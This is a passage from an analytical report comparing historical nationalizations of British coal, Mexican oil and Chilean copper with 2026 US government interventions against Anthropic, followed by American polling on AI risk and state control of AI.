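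A tribunal set the price of the mines at about £165 million, and the owners received additional compensation for other assets such as coke ovens and brickworks. The smallest mines could stay private under license. Anyone who lived near a mine knew the reasons for nationalization, which included old equipment, dangerous conditions and decades of bitter disputes between owners and miners. Notices went up at the pits announcing that the National Coal Board now managed them "on behalf of the people".

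The Conservatives opposed the bill in Parliament, and the owners concentrated on how much they would be paid. There was no armed resistance. The miners had campaigned for nationalization for decades, but they were soon in conflict with their new employer. In the summer of 1947, a dispute began at Grimethorpe, in Yorkshire, over how much coal each man had to cut, and it spread to dozens of other pits.

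The worst violence came much later, after the National Coal Board planned to close pits in 1984. Most miners went on strike for up to a year, and pickets fought the police. Their union had once asked the state to own the industry, and the government now wanted to shrink it. A peaceful takeover can lead to opposition later, because workers who lose their jobs in a state industry can blame the government directly.

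### Mexican oil, 1938

On March 18, 1938, President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico announced on the radio that he was expropriating the foreign oil companies, which were mainly British and American. His decree relied on the 1917 constitution, which gave the nation ownership of its oil, and on a 1936 expropriation law. Mexico promised to pay within ten years. The main American companies settled for about $24 million in 1942 and the British for $81 million in 1947, both plus interest.

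Most Mexicans understood why President Lázaro Cárdenas seized the foreign oil companies in 1938. Oil workers had gone on strike the year before, and a labor board had ordered the companies to raise their pay. The companies appealed to Mexico's Supreme Court, lost, and still refused. To many people, the companies seemed to be claiming that Mexican law didn't apply to them. Huge crowds marched in support of Cárdenas. Women lined up at the Palace of Fine Arts in Mexico City to donate jewelry, and sometimes chickens, to help compensate the companies. Even Catholic bishops encouraged donations, although Catholic rebels had fought a war against the government only a decade earlier.

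The companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil, and Mexico broke off diplomatic relations with Britain after a series of sharp British notes. Saturnino Cedillo, a former agriculture minister who had a private army and dominated the state of San Luis Potosí, led an armed revolt that May. His side condemned the expropriation, but Cedillo had already fallen out with Cárdenas over land reform and the central government's efforts to reduce his power. Cárdenas traveled to San Luis Potosí and appealed to people there. The revolt attracted little support, and soldiers killed Cedillo in January 1939.

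Cedillo's revolt shows that popularity does not fully protect a president from violence. Cárdenas was about as popular as a president can be, but Cedillo had an army and an old grudge against him and rebelled anyway. The popularity of the expropriation probably helped keep the revolt small.

### Chile, 1971–1973

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970 after winning less than 37% of the vote. His opponents controlled Congress, but on July 11, 1971, Congress voted unanimously to amend the constitution and nationalize the large copper mines, most of which belonged partly to the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott. Chileans across the political spectrum thought the country should own its main export. Allende then deducted $774 million for "excess" past profits from the two companies' compensation, leaving them with essentially nothing. Kennecott asked European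 courts to block payments for Chilean copper, and the US government restricted credit to Chile.

Allende also wanted the state to control much of the rest of the economy, but Congress would not agree. His government instead bought shares and used a 1932 decree that let officials take over companies that failed to supply essential goods. Workers occupied factories to force the government to take them over, and hundreds of businesses came under state control. Officials said they wanted only the largest companies, but many owners of smaller ones didn't believe them.

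In October 1972, a plan for a state trucking company in Chile's remote south set off a national strike by truck owners, many of whom had only one or two trucks. Shopkeepers, doctors and bus owners joined them. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was funding President Salvador Allende's opponents, and some of the money probably reached the strikers, but so many people probably would not have stopped work without fears of their own. Allende's supporters organized their own food deliveries. He ended the strike by bringing military commanders into his cabinet. During a second truck strike in 1973, there were many bombings and acts of sabotage, and on September 11 the armed forces overthrew him. Allende died during the coup, and the dictatorship that followed killed thousands of people.

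The copper nationalization was the biggest of Allende's takeovers and the one with the least compensation, but the rulers who violently overthrew his government kept the mines. They agreed in 1974 to pay Anaconda and Kennecott, and the state still owns the mines.

### Comparing the cases

Chile appears twice in this comparison because the copper vote and the later takeovers differed so much.

| Case | Legislation | Compensation | War or visible emergency | Time limit | Threat to many small owners | Reaction |
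|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | Yes | Based on past income | War | 21 months after peace | No | Accepted until the war ended |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | Yes, but disputed | Company kept ownership | War, but a weak link to it | Temporary by law | No | Unpopular but peaceful |
| US fissile material, 1946 | Yes | Promised; little to pay for | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | No | Peaceful lobbying |
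| British coal, 1947 | Yes, after an election | Set by a tribunal | Coal shortages | None | No; smallest mines could stay private | Peaceful; strikes later |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Decree under existing law | Paid years later | Companies defied the Supreme Court | None | No | Mass support; one regional revolt |
| Chilean copper, 1971 | Unanimous vote | Almost none until 1974 | No | None | No | Support at home; retaliation from abroad |
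| Other Chilean takeovers, 1971–1973 | Old decree; no new law | Varied | Growing economic crisis | None | Yes | Mass strikes, sabotage, coup |

Legislation was more consistently associated with peaceful acceptance than any other government action. But Truman's unlawful steel seizure in 1952 was also peaceful, so seizing industry without legislation doesn't necessarily lead to violence. A legislative vote may help mostly because it shows that a takeover already has broad support and gives opponents a chance to change its terms. Chile's unanimous 1971 vote to nationalize copper, for example, probably reflected a consensus more than it created one.

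Compensation affected public opinion less than one might expect. Mexicans and Chileans supported takeovers that left foreign owners unpaid for years, and Americans disliked the Montgomery Ward seizure even though the company kept its property. Payment matters more to the owners, who may have powerful allies. The oil and copper companies could turn to foreign courts, buyers and governments. The owners of an American AI company would have influence at home and could spend money on elections.

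An emergency helped people accept a takeover when they could connect the emergency to the industry, as they could with the railroads. It was unnecessary where a takeover had been popular for years, as in British coal. Time limits also helped only in some cases. A time limit made the rail takeover easier to accept, and the reaction to McAdoo's five-year plan suggests that people took the deadline seriously. But British miners would have been furious if the government had promised to give the mines back.

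The threat to small owners stands out in Chile. Few Chileans were likely to meet an owner of a company like Anaconda, but almost everyone knew a shopkeeper or a truck driver. A government that took over three or four AI developers would directly threaten few small owners, but it would threaten many more if it also restricted the open models that small businesses build on or made people register the powerful chips they had at home. The Chilean case suggests that the government would need to state clearly where it would stop, and people would need to believe it. This is close to Levi's argument that consent depends on trust.

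Workers' attitudes may have mattered as much as any of this. The railroad workers, the Montgomery Ward union, the British miners and the Mexican oil workers all wanted the state to step in, usually because they expected better pay or treatment. Chile's copper miners mostly supported nationalization too, though many at the El Teniente mine went on strike against Allende over pay in 1973. Governments could therefore count on the workers whose skills they needed. Leading AI researchers would probably be worse off working for a government, so a state that took over their companies might be the first of these to face a reluctant workforce.

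These comparisons are weak evidence because there are only six cases, and choosing them for their contrasts makes the differences look clearer than they would in a random sample. Iran, for example, does not fit the pattern. Its parliament voted to nationalize the British-run oil industry in 1951, with enormous public support and little threat to small owners, and a coup backed by the CIA and British intelligence overthrew the prime minister two years later. Each case also had many causes. Chile faced runaway inflation, food shortages, a hostile superpower and a deeply divided electorate, and it might have had a coup even if Allende had left the trucking industry alone.

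All six governments also wanted the industry to keep producing. None took over an industry because its product might kill everyone, and none faced opponents who wanted to destroy the technology, as the Luddites destroyed textile machinery. The cases are therefore more relevant to a government that wants to use AI than to one that wants to stop it. A shutdown would take away something people already use, with no wage increase or cheap coal to offer in return, and its benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

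## How US interventions in AI companies went in 2026

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic loosen the limits on its AI model, and Anthropic sued. In June the government ordered the company to withdraw two newer models, and it complied. These interventions are the closest thing so far to a test of how people react when the state takes control of AI, though neither was a takeover.

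### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI's capabilities in mind.

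The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the military could probably have broken them without the company finding out. The dispute was therefore largely about who had the right to set limits.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

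Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label in a post on X and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon completed the paperwork the following week.

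Many agencies did not wait for it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and a message inside the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Within a week, the Treasury had lost access and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. Some agencies, including NASA, took only provisional steps, but Lin's order does not mention any that openly refused. Officials could help stop a government takeover of AI, but here they acted on a social media post. However, dropping a supplier is much easier than seizing one, and few civil servants would risk their careers over their office's choice of chatbot.

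Parts of the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, called the company an "unacceptable" threat in a March 2 memo, but two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

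### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252, a defense procurement law, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal purchasing. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

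District Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that this meant covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The company also could not change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon was running it.

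The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its top intelligence official, but the Pentagon used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government also conceded that no law let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company.

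On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2–1. The 2018 act covers "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of risky acts runs from sabotage to "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). On this reading, an honest supplier can be a risk under the 2018 act even though it is not an adversary under Section 3252.

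Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced terms it disliked. The National Law Review gives a more ordinary example: a company that rents out software might count as a risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

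The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws does not explain why. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority saw only a contract dispute, because the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy about AI safety. Both are probably partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every business that works with the military.

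The Pentagon had a reasonable case for using another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.) Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. It is hard to plan an operation around software that might refuse. But Lin had left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, and these arguments don't justify barring a company that supplies boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

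Anthropic lost the claim that bears most directly on presidential power. It argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but Judge Lin found it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. Trump was telling his own agencies what not to buy, whereas Truman, in the steel case, had taken control of private companies' property. So the Anthropic rulings don't settle whether a court would stop a president from seizing an AI company.

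How the D.C. Circuit handled urgency is more relevant to a seizure. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military got AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. All three agreed, including Henderson, who in May called the designation "a spectacular overreach". A president who seized an AI company during a war could expect at least some judges to let him keep it until they had heard the arguments.

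On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but the appeals court in California paused that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

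Winning in California therefore gave Anthropic only partial relief. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. Military contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they can use it for other clients. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development, but RedState, a conservative site that welcomed the Pentagon's win, reports that Anthropic had allowed it.

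The Supreme Court gave the steel owners a final ruling in 55 days, while Anthropic was still waiting for a final ruling after nine months. If jhallard is right that a seized model would fall behind its private rivals within three months, then by the time an AI company won a case like this one, its model could be too outdated for anyone to want.

### Who took Anthropic's side

Anthropic's supporters mostly helped by filing legal briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists filings from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Microsoft supported Anthropic in the California case, AP (2026) reported. The Washington docket shows only one brief filed for the government before the September ruling, from Thayer. These briefs reflect elite opinion at most, since hardly anyone else files briefs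 in procurement cases.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so some of its staff were defending a rival that their employer stood to replace. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the punishment would "chill" professional debate about catastrophic misuse. If a government seized one developer and staff resigned, it might hope to recruit replacements from the others. These briefs are a small sign that it could have trouble doing so, though signing a brief is much easier than turning down a job.

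Customers were more cautious. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Contractors began looking for alternatives. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Each of these companies could see what had happened to Anthropic and had its own contracts to protect, so officials did not have to threaten them one by one.

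Investors were much less worried. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut to date, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A company that can still raise that much money has good reason to keep fighting in court rather than do anything more desperate.

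### The order that shut two models

Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, explains that classified tests would determine which models the scheme covered. The government would get 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal. Trusted partners get the model next and the public usually later still, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

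The order was voluntary for legal as well as political reasons. An article in Just Security, a site about national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used another way to stop a release. The Commerce Department issued the export order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public. Export law often treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company with so many users presumably has no quick way to check who is a citizen, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone.

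The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards in Fable 5. The company replied that the weakness was narrow, that other models had similar ones, and that it did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Some observers suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. Outsiders had no good way to judge between these explanations without seeing the order or the evidence.

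The most likely legal basis for the directive is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly, to cover every foreigner in the world. A judge might well have found that this went too far, but the government allowed a partial release on June 26 and lifted the restrictions around July 1. The episode lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule on its legality.

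### Critics at home and abroad

Nearly all the reported resistance to the June order was verbal. Critics who agree about little else objected to it. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called it "baffling", because the same administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "significant escalation" in political control of computing. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute often at odds with Trump, called the ban "chaotic".

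Allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems, and lost access to it overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a nation that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The order to Anthropic subjected allies to the sudden loss of access that the memorandum was meant to prevent for the United States. They could respond by building their own systems or buying them elsewhere.

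Some people blamed the company instead. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that Amodei had brought the order on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering". In November the America First Policy Institute urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the Pentagon case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company's warnings about AI can evidently make state control look more reasonable, even when the company itself loses as a result.

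Amodei had called for government action two days before the June order. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for specific dangers, under rules that applied to every developer. The June order was unpublished and addressed to one company. Tyler's research on fair procedures would predict that people who support rules like those Amodei proposed might still resent such an order, even if both approaches removed the same dangerous model from sale.

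### Is this licensing?

On June 26, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still partly in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval system "almost vibes-based", as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS.

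Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued this on the day of OpenAI's announcement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the testing framework "voluntary" in name only. The critics reasoned that the government can switch off a model after its release and has shown that it will. A developer that has spent billions on a new model would therefore be foolish to release it without asking first, even though the executive order calls testing voluntary.

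*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, emphasizes that the order forbids officials from using it to create "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A developer could skip the tests without breaking the law. Two interventions in one month also don't prove that officials approve every release. But the arrangement may have given developers fewer safeguards than licensing would. Unlike people applying for a driver's license, they had no published criteria, no clear deadline and no obvious way to challenge a refusal.

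The administration reportedly finalized the testing framework in early August and declined to make it public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, reported in October that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous capabilities could help people misuse them, but that would not justify hiding the procedure too. Secrecy creates an accountability gap, in which people are harmed but cannot tell who is accountable. A business that lost a model it relied on would not know whether to complain to the developer, the Commerce Department or the White House.

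In the fall the administration turned back toward voluntary promises, at least in public. On September 29, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, agreeing to safety controls and outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The name follows a September order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The name does not mean that the government has built or taken over a superintelligent system.

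The force's vice chair is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo against it. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The article objects that the government has set rules for companies but none for itself, so a future administration could use the same powers against a company it considered too "woke". This is close to Herd's scenario, in which officials control AI companies by making requests that are risky to refuse. The main difference is that Herd imagined the public would not know.

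### What the peaceful reaction can't settle

The legal filings and news accounts of these interventions describe no violent resistance to the government's actions. They might leave out minor incidents such as a threat or a broken window, but a serious attack on the Pentagon or the Commerce Department over AI would have been major news.

People had few reasons to turn to violence. Anthropic kept its property, its managers and its own copies of its models. Users who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to another model, and they regained access in less than three weeks. The company had a realistic chance in court and won part of its case. Nobody made its researchers work for the military, so their willingness to resign in protest went largely untested. In terms of the global game, violent resistance would have been risky, and people would have gained very little by winning.

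The people most likely to attack an AI company also had little reason to object when a government order in June took two of the world's most powerful models out of use. The Pentagon dispute could have angered opponents of autonomous weapons, but Anthropic was already contesting it on their behalf, with support from 149 retired judges.

The interventions are better evidence of how quickly the government can act. Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, and Anthropic shut down two leading models on the day it announced the export order. The government could control who used an AI model without buying a share, sending in soldiers or asking Congress. Keeping that control might be harder. If an order permanently shut down every leading American model, customers would have only older or foreign ones, and AI companies would have no reason to cooperate in the hope of getting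 their products back.

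## What surveys show about AI risk, state control and violence

Most Americans want the government to have more power over AI, but they don't trust the people who would use that power. Very few support political violence when pollsters ask about specific acts, although vaguer questions have produced much higher estimates of support. Polls are the most direct evidence of whether people see government control as legitimate, because they reach ordinary people as well as the lawyers, executives and activists who dominated the disputes of 2026.

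### Worry and understanding

In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who think AI is developing too fast has been fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, even though 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

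About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found a similar gap among 1,690 adults questioned on June 18 and 19. It found that 46% were very concerned about "AI systems acting in ways that humans can no longer control or shut down", and 25% about falling behind China. A government that took over AI companies to win a race, as Aschenbrenner predicted, would be addressing the less common concern.

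In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Many more saw a high risk that it would hack secure computers (73%) or eliminate many jobs (65%).

All of these questions measure worry rather than understanding. One truck driver told the AP that he feared for his job and brought up *The Terminator*, adding that "people relate to that". He may be right to worry, but the film wouldn't help him judge whether a government takeover would make AI safer. Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity with AI and negative views of it both rose in every age group, but people can use a chatbot every day without learning much about its dangers. None of these pollsters asked the factual questions needed to test understanding, such as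 whether developers can reliably tell what goals a model has learned, or whether a government could recall a model after someone had copied its weights.

Surveys therefore can't yet show whether people who understand AI risk better are more willing to accept state control. The closest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among people who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive effects. But pessimism about AI and support for more regulation could both come from a general dislike of technology companies.

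### Regulating, owning and running

Support seems to shrink as the government's role grows from regulating AI companies to running them. The table combines results from Verasight, YouGov (2026), The Washington Times (2025), ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). The surveys differ in their samples and question wording, so small gaps between rows mean little.

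| Government role | What pollsters asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | More or less regulation of AI | YouGov, April 2026 | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more, 4% less |
| Block | Giving the federal government "authority to block the release of an AI system" found to pose a risk | Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Own a share | A senator's bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" | Verasight, June 2026, 849 adults | 69% support |
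| Own a share | The same bill, with Bernie Sanders named | Verasight, June 2026, 841 adults | 64% support |
| Own a share | Whether the government "should have a stake" in national security firms that get taxpayer money | The Washington Times, August 2025 | 62% in favor |
| Compel | Using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | ITIF, February 2026, 1,976 adults | 35% support, 45% oppose |
| Own and run | Public ownership and operation of AI | Jacobin, September 2026, Democratic voters | Far more support than oppose |

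The 69% support for the stock transfer probably overstates its popularity. Respondents had to choose a side because Verasight didn't offer "not sure" on that question. When other questions in the same survey offered a noncommittal answer, between a third and a half of respondents usually chose it. Only 21% supported the bill strongly. The wording also made the fund sound like a gift to the public, without mentioning its votes and board seats or the possible effects on retirement savings.

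Support was five points lower when the question named Sanders, a difference that could be due to chance with about 850 people in each group. The drop was larger among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* shows that new data center plans also draw less support when pollsters mention Trump. People would know which president had announced a takeover of AI companies, so polls that name a politician are probably more realistic.

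There is much less evidence about public support for the government running AI companies. Chance Phillips, who wrote the Jacobin article, commissioned the September poll from the Center for Strategic Politics, and it questioned only Democratic voters. Phillips writes that a supermajority backed public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority backed it for railroads. For AI, he claims only that supporters outnumbered opponents, so support may have fallen short of a majority even among Democrats. National support would probably be lower. Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* argues that even voters who like the word "socialism" mostly have health care and housing in mind, and "are not asking for government ownership of the economy".

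People also tend to favor a middle course when pollsters make them choose. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. A government that seized the leading companies would go much further than most of these people asked for.

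### Whose side people took in the Anthropic disputes

In February and March 2026, when the Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use, several polls found that more people sided with the company than with the government. Morning Consult conducted one of them for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, two days before the Pentagon's deadline. In that survey, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access.

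Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a poll of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, found that 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth and 21% with neither. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

The purpose of the access mattered too. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,251 likely voters surveyed in early March thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. For analyzing Americans' personal data, the figure was 66%. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, so it had a preferred answer, but the 13-point difference is still informative because the same people answered both questions.

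Opinion was very different in Verasight's June survey, which ran while both of Anthropic's newest models were switched off under the Commerce Department's order. In safety disputes, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say and 15% thought AI companies should. This time, similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

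The most likely explanation is that many people backed whichever side wanted tighter limits on AI. In February the government wanted to remove limits, and in June it wanted to impose them. Most of the change came from Democrats, who had little reason to like the Trump administration, which supports the suspicion that people care more about what control is for than about who has it. But the questions differed. Change Research named Hegseth, which would have reminded people of their party, while Verasight asked about "the government" in general. A better test would ask the same people about both purposes in the same words.

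### Wanting state power and distrusting the state

Americans have little confidence in the government or the companies that might control AI. In an early 2026 Fox News poll (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the October AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue. In the June Verasight survey, only 9% of people thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves.

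Many of the same people must therefore want federal power over AI and doubt that the government will use it well. If 81% support the power to block unsafe systems and 63% lack faith in federal regulation, the two groups must overlap by at least 44% of the population. (The polls covered slightly different populations, so this is a rough figure.)

People who distrust the government may still want it to restrain companies if they distrust companies more. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech.

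Letting officials block an AI model also takes less trust than letting them run one. Users have to wait for a better model if the government blocks a harmless one, but a government that runs a powerful model could use it against them. In March, 76% of adults were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans (Rocco, 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). Many of them could still consistently support letting the government block releases.

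People who tell pollsters that "the government" should have the final say may also be picturing a careful agency full of engineers, when a real seizure might be led by a defense secretary posting on X. In the ITIF survey, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted to make decisions about AI, though only 22% chose it, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that adults most wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientists to decide how advanced AI develops.

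Verasight's question about blocking unsafe systems avoids this problem because it concerns a system that "is found to pose a risk", but it doesn't specify who found the risk or whether anyone checked. People disagreed about exactly this in June 2026, because officials published no evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous. The 81% support is good evidence that Americans accept a federal veto in principle, but weak evidence that they would accept a particular use of it.

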